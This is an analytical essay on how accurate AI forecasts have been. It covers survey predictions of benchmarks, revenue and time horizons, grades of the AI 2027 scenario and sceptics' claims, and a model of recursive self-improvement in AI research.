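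For SWE-bench Verified, some respondents pointed out that companies train hard for it and that scores usually rise quickly in the middle of the range. Both arguments were reasonable, but 88% was still a very demanding forecast. Together, the models Epoch had tested had solved 87% of the problems, so the best single model would have had to do slightly better than all of them combined. A few forecasts for RE-Bench exceeded the maximum possible score of about 1.8, an error that forecasters can easily avoid by looking up a test's ceiling.

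The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath involved some luck. About a third of respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3's sudden gain on that test. Epoch reports that the median before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median after it was about 10% too high. Some other forecasters overreacted more. In February 2025, the median of 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024) was 65.7%. The Epoch researcher who analysed the survey had also expected a score clearly above 50%. People seem to have treated a sudden jump as a lasting increase in the rate of progress on this test, and some also started from too high a figure. OpenAI had measured o3's score at about 25%, but the best score in Epoch's tests of o3 was 18.7%.

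Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and about a third did. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, so these respondents were much better calibrated than Carlini's readers. However, they were all forecasting the same five outcomes, so one more surprise like Cybench would have made hundreds of them look overconfident.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models.

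| Risk | Possible change | Median probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | No answer, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The forecasters were wrong about biological and chemical weapons partly because they focused on whether a model could invent a new kind of threat. OpenAI's definition also covered giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and Epoch thinks GPT-5.2 probably met that condition. Three yes-or-no questions are too few to judge calibration, and they test how well people predict a company's decisions as much as how well they predict what its models will do.

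One-year accuracy was a poor guide to whose long-term views were right. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. Three employees of the AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting very fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. All three lost the most ground on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" put the world on track for the respondents' median date of 2030. That inference is weak because respondents with later dates forecast the benchmarks about as accurately. In the 2022 tournament, too, short-term accuracy had almost no relation to people's estimates of long-term risk.

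### Where the revenue forecast went wrong

Respondents' worst miss was on revenue, where the median forecast was barely half the result. Like Cotra, they had started from an outdated figure, in their case $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Keeping their implied growth and changing only the start gives:

implied growth = 16 / 4.7 = 3.4 times

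corrected forecast = 6.4 × 3.4 = $21.8 billion

The outdated starting figure therefore explains $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion gap between forecast and result. The other $8.6 billion comes from growth, which was 4.75-fold rather than the 3.4-fold respondents assumed. The two causes matter about equally in proportional terms, because the true starting figure was 36% higher than the one respondents saw and the true growth multiple was 40% higher than the assumed one. Multiplying 1.36 by 1.40 gives 1.9, the ratio of the result to the forecast.

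Even this correction may be generous. Many respondents who explained their reasoning assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Confusion between annualised and full-year revenue probably played a small part. Of 33 explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to full-year revenue.

Respondents made the opposite error on public concern, and the starting value had little to do with it. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the top national problem to grow about fivefold, but it grew by about half. A no-change forecast would have been off by around 0.2 percentage points, while the median forecast was off by 1.4. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety worries to draw much more attention to AI. Respondents may also have picked round numbers without much thought, as Epoch suspects.

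### Benchmark forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, and its questions resolve at the end of the year. Traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a play-money prediction market that copies one of the survey's questions, already appear to have missed by a wide margin. In February, they gave a 71% chance to a score between 50% and 80%, and only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. The top range was still at 4% in May, but GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. Epoch's correction of the test in June explains only a small part of the miss.

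The largest ongoing source of expert forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts that includes highly cited scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. The first survey covered the original three tiers of FrontierMath, on which the record score was then 19%.

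| End of | Experts' median | Experts' 75th percentile | Public's median | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 41% | 27% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 55% | 70% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 93% | 50% | |

The 75th percentile here is the value that a typical expert gave only a 25% chance of exceeding. The 2025 result was just below that value, so the surprise was not unusually large. By September 2026, however, AI had passed what experts considered a high score for 2030. The June correction makes this comparison somewhat unfair to the experts, as it does for the Manifold traders.

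The experts' written explanations suggest one source of error. Many who gave low forecasts thought progress had passed its fastest phase and was approaching the flat end of an S-curve. That was strange, because a score of 19% is still below the steepest part of such a curve. Other sceptics doubted language models could ever do advanced mathematics, and one mathematician called them "linguistic pattern-replication machines". They were claiming a permanent limit, and extrapolating from the scores couldn't have shown at the time whether they were right.

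In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares several groups' forecasts, including his own as a LEAP member, with the results. He writes that he expected 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. But LEAP's members gave forecasts for 2025, 2027 and 2030, and the experts' median for 2025 was 31%, so his 32% was probably for the end of 2025. In that case he was nine percentage points too low, a much smaller miss than the one he describes. His forecast of 97% for 2030 was much too slow, whichever year the 32% was for.

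LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, were out of date almost at once. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert surveyed between 20 November and 20 December 2025 expected a best score of 14% on the hard problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 had reached 33%. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

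But the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and 53% would be eight. A reader commented under the institute's post that the four previous best models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than those models combined. The experts underestimated progress, but calling this five years of progress in a few weeks would greatly overstate it.

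### Time horizons and AI at work

In April and May 2026, LEAP members forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

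These medians are almost exactly what the older trend implies. The survey opened 255 days before the end of the year. Over that period, doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours gives 3.5 hours, while doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours. Panel members may not have done this calculation, but their answers are consistent with no speed-up in 2024. Todd had predicted about 6 hours, close to the faster trend.

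LEAP's longer forecasts imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. The median expert expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 takes only 1.2 doublings, which implies a doubling time of between two and just over three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. Starting from Claude Mythos Preview's result in May 2026, the four-month doubling trend reaches eight hours in October 2026 and the seven-month trend in February 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but a forecast for 2027 based on their dates also assumes one.

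Forecasters' apparent underestimate of AI use at work reflects a baseline that was later revised upward. Todd says that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and that the result was 5.7%. LEAP's organisers had told panel members that the share in late 2024 was 2%, based on an early version of a study. Murphy and colleagues note that a later version implied about 4.1%, with a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. Forecasters therefore expected the share to double. If the 5.7% comes from comparable data, the share grew by only about 40%, so they overestimated its growth.

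Surveys also cover events that have no trend to extend. The median LEAP expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, by 2030. That is about 4% a year if the chance is the same each year. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, though mathematicians could take several years to confirm the proof. If the proof holds up, something most forecasters considered unlikely will have happened within about a year, while progress on the ECI was fairly steady, so an accurate forecast of the index would have helped little in predicting it.

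### Would a plain trend forecast have done better?

For revenue, extrapolating the previous year's growth would clearly have been more accurate than the superforecasters' prediction. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the companies had already passed $100 billion by July. This agrees with the $105 billion that You and Bye give for August. The two companies started the year at about $30 billion, so the superforecasters expected revenue to triple, whereas it had grown 4.7 times the previous year. Repeating that growth would have given $141 billion. The latest figures, from September and October, total about $131 billion, so even the trend forecast may be too low.

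Forecasting the two companies separately gives a similar total, but the results for each company were different. Early in 2026, Epoch AI warned that extending recent revenue trends was "an aggressive way to forecast", since very fast growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, though a separate fit by Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic's growth had slowed to 7-fold a year since July 2025. With the slower rate for Anthropic, revenue would rise during 2026 from about $21 billion to $71 billion at OpenAI and from about $9 billion to $63 billion at Anthropic. OpenAI was close to this forecast path in September, at about $50 billion. Anthropic had reached $81 billion by the end of October and was growing faster than even its older trend, so the apparent slowdown had been a poor guide.

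The table compares survey medians with simple extrapolations from the figures available at the time, after correcting the outdated starting value for revenue.

| Forecast | Survey median | Simple extrapolation | Latest or final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $20 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $141 billion | about $131 billion (autumn) |
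| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.5 hours (older rate) or 6.4 hours (recent rate) | 3.1 hours (May) |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% (experts) | 34% (straight line) or 77% (log-odds) | 40.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.4% (no change) | about 0.6% |

The first row shows what revenue would have been if it had tripled again, as it did in 2024. This estimate is more accurate than the survey's, but mostly because it uses the right starting value.

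Extrapolation does not always beat the experts, as FrontierMath shows. According to Murphy and colleagues, the best score rose from 1% for a model of June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. Log-odds are normally the better scale for a test score, but extending that rise in log-odds gives 77% by the end of 2025, much further from the actual score than the experts' 31%. A straight line in percentages happens to do better. Reasoning models arrived during that period, so the log-odds forecast extends a sudden gain on one test as if it were the normal pace.

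The choice of rate matters as much as the decision to extrapolate. In March 2025, Todd published numbers for what a "continuation of trend" would imply by the end of 2026. By his own count, about three were on track and three or four were too slow. It was unclear then whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old and new rates. He also tended to think about test scores in percentage points when he should have used a logarithmic scale. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both habits in late 2025.

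Forecasting a rate between the old and new ones was defensible in early 2025, when the new rate had lasted less than a year. Damping a trend improves forecasts on average, and the cautious panels would have been more accurate if growth had been slower in 2025 and 2026. These surveys cover only a few years in which AI kept beating expectations, so they can't show how well trend forecasts do when progress slows. Adding a fixed amount of optimism to every answer would have improved the forecasts for revenue, cybersecurity and mathematics, but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern.

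## How accurate have bold scenarios and sceptical predictions been?

Survey respondents all answer the same questions, usually with terms defined in advance. The best-known predictions about AI, however, come from individuals who choose their own questions and wording and often grade themselves. Whether bold or sceptical, a prediction is right only if what the forecaster described happened by the stated date, and it deserves more credit if well-informed people doubted it at the time.

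### The pace of *AI 2027*

The most widely discussed bold forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company automates its programming, then its research, and builds superintelligence (AI far better than any person at mental work) by the end of 2027. The paper's stated goal was predictive accuracy, and it included many figures that people could check later.

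Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the five people who wrote *AI 2027*, check its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimate a "pace of progress" for each prediction, which is 1 if events are on schedule and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
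| First valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |

The scenario started from a score of 72% on SWE-bench Verified, so AI gained 2.5 of the 13 points predicted. By the simplest calculation, that is about a fifth of the predicted pace. OpenAI's value rose from $300 billion to $500 billion in six months instead of two, about a third of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, and computing power grew mostly on schedule.

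The overall grade for 2025 was about 65%, but it depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo consider less informative than what AI can do, so they average within each category first and then across categories. This gives 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In the scenario, AI advances rapidly from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly in future, which would move the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

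They raised the grade to about 75% in July 2026, and in August the group put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it averaged them. Part of the rise may come from the August version leaving out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the poor result on SWE-bench Verified. At a pace of 75%, a company would fully automate its programming in mid-2027.

The scenario's predictions are not always clear. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. The measure of AI's effect on programmers' productivity has a different problem, since the authors later decided that they had overestimated this effect in early 2025, before METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

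Suppose they had estimated the speed-up at 1.2 times at the start of the year and predicted 1.5 by the end, but later decided the true figures were 1.1 and 1.25. The real gain would be 0.15, half of what they predicted, but measured from their original starting estimate it would be only 0.05 out of 0.3, a pace of 17%. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that most of their very low grade on this measure, also 17%, came from such a revision. The authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, told readers that the grade was arguably too harsh for this reason.

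The authors also graded the story's events. They thought they had correctly predicted that early AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, and that programming would be automated first. They had imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was at most about two months. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, since China's government doesn't appear to have merged the country's AI projects. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which hardly grew in the survey they had chosen. They now wonder whether they should have used a different measure.

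These are the authors' own grades, though they published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results that others can check. More importantly, the grades cover only the years before AI does most of its own research in the story. Lunt, who expects language models to level off, accepts the scenario's forecasts of computing power as reasonable. He rejects the later part, where the authors estimate how long people would need for each step towards superintelligence and then divide by how much AI would speed up the work. Good grades for 2025 and 2026 don't test those estimates. The authors estimate that one step would take people 19 years, for example, and Lunt asks why it shouldn't be a month or a thousand years.

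### The most likely year and the median

Many readers misread the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive that year. Its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought superintelligence would more likely than not take longer. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median dates for AGI when *AI 2027* was published as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

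The most likely year comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, then 16% for 2027, 13% for 2028, 10% for 2029 and 8% for 2030, with the rest spread over later years or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 26%, and the median falls in 2030.

Several newspapers compared the authors' old most likely year with their new median and reported a long delay. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had actually moved two to three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's had moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. The AI Futures Project concedes that it had not displayed the old medians prominently, and in November 2025 it added a note to the scenario to explain the difference.

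In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that median had moved later by the time they published. He also said that a vague story is more likely to come true, while a detailed one gives people something specific to test, even if that particular path is unlikely.

The medians also affect how to read the grades. The middle of the scenario's rapid advance is 27 months after publication, while Kokotajlo's median, the middle of 2028, is 39 months after. If progress kept a constant pace relative to the scenario, his median implied about 70% of the scenario's speed, and Lifland's implied about 36%. The measured pace of 65% to 90% is close to or above what Kokotajlo expected, and well above what Lifland expected. This comparison is rough, because either of them may have expected a fast start followed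 by a slowdown. Still, both medians were later than the scenario's timeline, so events running behind the scenario don't by themselves show that either author's forecast was wrong.

### What company leaders said would happen

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, guessed in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of language models, quotes him in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, grades the claim as mostly false, but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as AI that is "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". With less than four weeks of 2026 left, this is almost certainly wrong too, as even the best models fell short in Hong's workplace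 test.

In March 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Taylor grades the first prediction as false in the relevant sense, because the number of lines isn't what matters. But Amodei was talking about the share of code, so critics also have to be careful not to judge a different claim. He didn't specify whose code he meant, or whether a throwaway script counts as much as a finished product. In autumn 2025, AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic added to its products, yet Anthropic's employees said it sped them up by only 20% to 40%. Amodei's literal claim was still probably false, and we could have learned little about productivity from a true version of it.

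The most important prediction that can soon be checked is Anthropic's. In March 2025, the company told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Ryan Greenblatt compares several versions of this prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Anthropic's blog post says "we expect" and attributes the prediction to an earlier essay by Amodei, which says only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and could also take much longer. The formal submission says that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumes that Anthropic meant a chance of about 50%.

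He also turns the description into testable criteria. Powerful AI should be able to do all or nearly all AI research without human help. It should be able to do the same for the remote scientific work of any one company in most fields, and for the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, and asked to be corrected if he had misunderstood it.

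Anthropic had given few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked out what 2026 would have to look like for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. He did this by compressing the schedule in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | one day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | two weeks |
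| September 2026 | 5 times | many months |
| December 2026 | | nearly all research engineering |
| December 2026, Greenblatt's own forecast | 1.75 times | almost one day |

Progress has been faster than Greenblatt forecast. He expected METR to measure a 50% time horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours at the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had reached both by May. He expected AI companies to have annualised revenue of around $100 billion by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed that figure by July 2026.

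The schedule for powerful AI still looks too fast. Greenblatt halves METR's horizons to estimate how AI would do on tasks inside a company. This gives about 8 hours in May 2026, when the schedule required nearly two weeks. The current horizon is roughly 130 hours, as estimated from ECI. Half of that is about a week and a half of work, so AI in December would still be a little short of the June checkpoint.

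Estimates of the speed-up for engineers differ even more. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 times for programming, which would be ahead of the schedule, while Kokotajlo's own estimate in the summer was 2 times, which would be behind it. Unless the two sides agree on who measures the speed-up, each could claim that 2026 supported its view.

Some predictions about AI at work failed more plainly. In early 2025, the head of Salesforce promised a "digital labor revolution" from AI agents. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Cal Newport concludes that this didn't happen, because agents for other kinds of work weren't as useful as those for programming. In one case he mentions, ChatGPT Agent tried for 14 minutes to choose an item from a drop-down menu and failed.

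At least one bold prediction has partly come true. In 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, but he didn't say how often they would have to succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that mark in February 2026 at a 50% success rate. The prediction was wrong for an 80% success rate, at which the longest time horizon METR had reported by May was 3.1 hours.

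Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false or probably false. Most of the errors came from overestimating AI. She warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect the most from AI, so her list doesn't show that forecasters in general are too optimistic. Her own prediction on the list was wrong because she expected too little progress.

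### Marcus's and Lunt's predictions

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025, sorted by how confident he was. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. Many of these were safe, such as his predictions that copyright lawsuits would continue, that models would keep making things up, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. His first prediction was that AGI wouldn't arrive in 2025. An October 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* shows that forecasters gave AGI only a 4% chance, so he deserves little credit for being right, though the chance may have looked higher in January.

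Marcus's most useful prediction concerned his bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, about a list of difficult tasks for AI to do by the end of 2027. Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of them by the end of 2025. Taylor graded this as correct, since AI could perhaps do one.

His less confident predictions had mixed results. He wrote that 2025 "could well be the year" when the values of major AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October. For 2026 he predicted that 2025 would be remembered as the peak of the bubble, but he added that valuations "may go up before they fall", so rising valuations can't refute him. Investors' confidence has not collapsed so far, and the companies' revenue has grown several times over.

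Other predictions he made for 2026 have held up. He said AGI wouldn't arrive, and by any strict definition it hasn't. He also said AI would become an issue in the American midterm elections. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) records that opposition to data centres became a campaign issue and that critics of the centres won primaries. He expected his 2026 predictions to do worse than his 2025 ones because he thought the field had become more realistic and open to new ideas.

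An older dispute shows how much a prediction's score can depend on wording. Marcus considers all seven of his main predictions for 2024 roughly correct, but a critic he asked to check them gave him 3.25 out of 7. For each prediction, the critic wrote the opposite and asked which version fitted events better. For example, Marcus had predicted seven to ten GPT-4-level models, and the critic counted more than 20.

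They disagreed most about Marcus's prediction of "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". He deserves credit for the part about GPT-5, because no model with that name appeared in 2024, although traders had given it a 76% chance. But reasoning models arrived that year and AI progress sped up, so "no massive advance" looks wrong.

Lunt's predictions run to the end of 2027 and can't be fully graded for another 13 months. He has been right so far that AI research wouldn't be fully automated, and people still mostly speak of superintelligence as something in the future. His central claim that AI will plateau by the end of 2027 is doing badly, because the ECI record in late November was above its trend. He also predicted that AI wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". If the apparent solution of a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026 holds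 up, it will count against that prediction unless it was unimportant or accidental.

Lunt's reasons have a similar problem. He distinguishes shallow thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, from deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new and useful connections. He believes that language models are good only at shallow thinking. Their networks have relatively few layers and can't go back to an earlier one, so in his view they can't explore many possible ideas at once as people do. But he also counts olympiad mathematics as shallow, because models have seen so many similar problems. He could call any future success shallow in the same way unless he decides beforehand which tasks require deep thinking.

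Some of Lunt's predictions are better defined. *AI 2027* has AI producing games of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027, and Lunt says this won't happen. He also expects the market for AI companions to at least double, and AI to learn to beat a wide variety of video games it hasn't played before. GPT-6 Astra's result on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 suggests progress towards the last of these, although the puzzles are much simpler than most commercial games.

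### The State of AI Report's own grades

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition. The predictions cover politics, business and research, and include both bold and sceptical ones. The 2026 edition counts two of the previous year's predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Since 2018, the report has graded 69 predictions, with 33 right (48%), 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The success rate rises to 57% if a partly right prediction counts as half.

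The latest set does worse on both counts, at 20% and 45%. Many of its predictions required several things to happen together. If each half of a prediction has a 70% chance and the two are independent, the chance of both happening is 49%. One prediction was that President Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump did issue an order against state laws, but the report's editors found no such ruling. They graded the prediction as partly right, though a strict grader would call it wrong.

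One of the two successes is also narrow. The report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the leading American ones on a major leaderboard. Kimi K3 ranked first on a leaderboard for web development, which the editors say doesn't make it the overall leader. The prediction was right as worded, but readers may have expected a broader lead.

Both bold and sceptical predictions have been wrong. The report wrongly predicted in 2023 that self-improving agents would far surpass the best existing results in a complex environment. A year later it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fade, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. Some failures were clear because the predictions gave precise numbers. For example, the chip-equipment maker ASML was predicted to be worth $500 billion but was worth about $165 billion.

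### Wording that suits both sides

A reader of Marcus's newsletter rewrote his list of predictions as if an enthusiast had made it. The claim that no system would do more than four of the bet's tasks became "one system could do up to four", and "AGI won't arrive in 2025" became "AGI could arrive as soon as 2026!" Both versions fit the same events, but they would lead readers to expect very different things.

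Much of this trouble comes from the word "could", because a claim that something could happen isn't refuted if it doesn't happen. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, as calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He might have meant a 20% chance or a 60% chance, and if 2027 passed without AGI, that would count much more heavily against a forecast of 60%.

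Even a careful forecaster can discover too late that a term was unclear. Cotra predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she writes that she decided in the summer, after AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, that this prediction had clearly failed, but then found the question more ambiguous than she had assumed.

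Among claims with a clear meaning and a date, Musk's and Amodei's failed because AI didn't reach the very high level they expected in time. On the sceptical side, Marcus was right that AI wouldn't reach such a level but wrong to suggest that valuations would begin to fall, and the plateau Lunt predicted hasn't appeared. A notable success was the revenue forecast in *AI 2027*, since respondents to the AI Digest survey had expected far less. Steady growth without an immediate leap to human-level work would have produced most of these results. But there are only a few clear, dated claims, and people remember them partly because they were extreme.

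Several predictions for 2027 will be no easier to grade. One of the State of AI Report's nine new forecasts is just "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. Another forecast, which is easier to check, is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to the underlying model. That would be a much smaller achievement than AGI, but people who disagree about AGI could agree on whether it had happened.

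## What could make the next year break the trend?

*AI 2027*, like most forecasts of dramatic change, depends on AI doing AI research. The research produces better AI, which does better research, and progress gets faster with each round. This is the main reason to expect 2027 to beat the trend. Progress could also fall below the trend if chips and power run out or companies decide to slow down. Other events would affect only when the public gets a new model, or how well outsiders can measure progress, without changing progress itself.

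### When a research loop feeds itself

Researchers have used AI to help build better AI for years without setting off an explosion, so the important question is how strong the loop is. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if staff, chips and all other outside inputs stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In its simplest form, the loop has three steps:

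1. Better AI raises a company's research output.
2. More research makes training more efficient, so the company needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability.
3. More efficient training produces better AI.

The second step gets harder over time, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs and training efficiency have both been tripling every year. On that assumption, researchers have needed three times as much input each year to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

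Acceleration is self-sustaining if the strengths of the three steps multiply to more than 1:

(response of research to better AI) × (response of efficiency to research) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The second term is about 1, since inputs and efficiency have grown at the same rate. The third is about 6.5, meaning a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the ECI. The first term therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point must raise research output by at least about 15%.

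Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. They spread it over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so the speed-up grows by about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

The table shows how the pace of progress changes at different strengths if a company freezes its staff and chips. The starting pace is about 7 ECI points a year, which is what tripling efficiency adds. The calculation assumes that doubling research output would double the pace if the work didn't get harder.

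| Extra research output per ECI point | Pace at the start | After 7 points | After 14 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 7 a year | 4.8 a year | 3.3 a year |
| 15% | 7 a year | 7 a year | 7 a year |
| 20% | 7 a year | 9.4 a year | 12.7 a year |

If a company's staff and chips stay fixed, the loop fades at 9% and sustains itself at 20%, because the threshold is 15%. But real companies keep adding staff and chips, and a loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a great deal. If outside inputs keep growing as usual, the same equations imply that the loop eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1 / (1 − s), where s is the loop's strength divided by the threshold. At 9%, s is 9/15, or 0.6, so progress ends up 2.5 times as fast as it would be with no help from AI.

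That is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speed-up is very likely an overestimate, and it applies to employees' work, which is only one input to research. If we use Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speed-up instead, each point adds about 4.4%, s is about 0.3, and the multiplier is 1.4. This matches METR's estimate of the recent speed-up across several companies, but both figures are so rough that they could easily agree by chance. A forecaster who rejects an explosion in 2027 could still reasonably expect noticeably faster progress that year.

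The strength of the loop can also change. It has probably been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But it could fall again if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training uses equal amounts of computing power on two processes, and AI helps researchers improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. That would add about 4.5 ECI points, or four months of progress at the usual rate. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it would look like a jump on a chart of the ECI.

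Computing power for experiments is another possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models. If agents suggest ten times as many ideas, labs will still need enough chips to test them.

### What the companies have measured

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it.

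Even a rise this fast may not have changed the pace of research much. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require a share of 50%, and a tenfold speed-up would require 90%. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to check the results. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of the pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic's own index, 1.9 times, is close to a doubling but uncertain.

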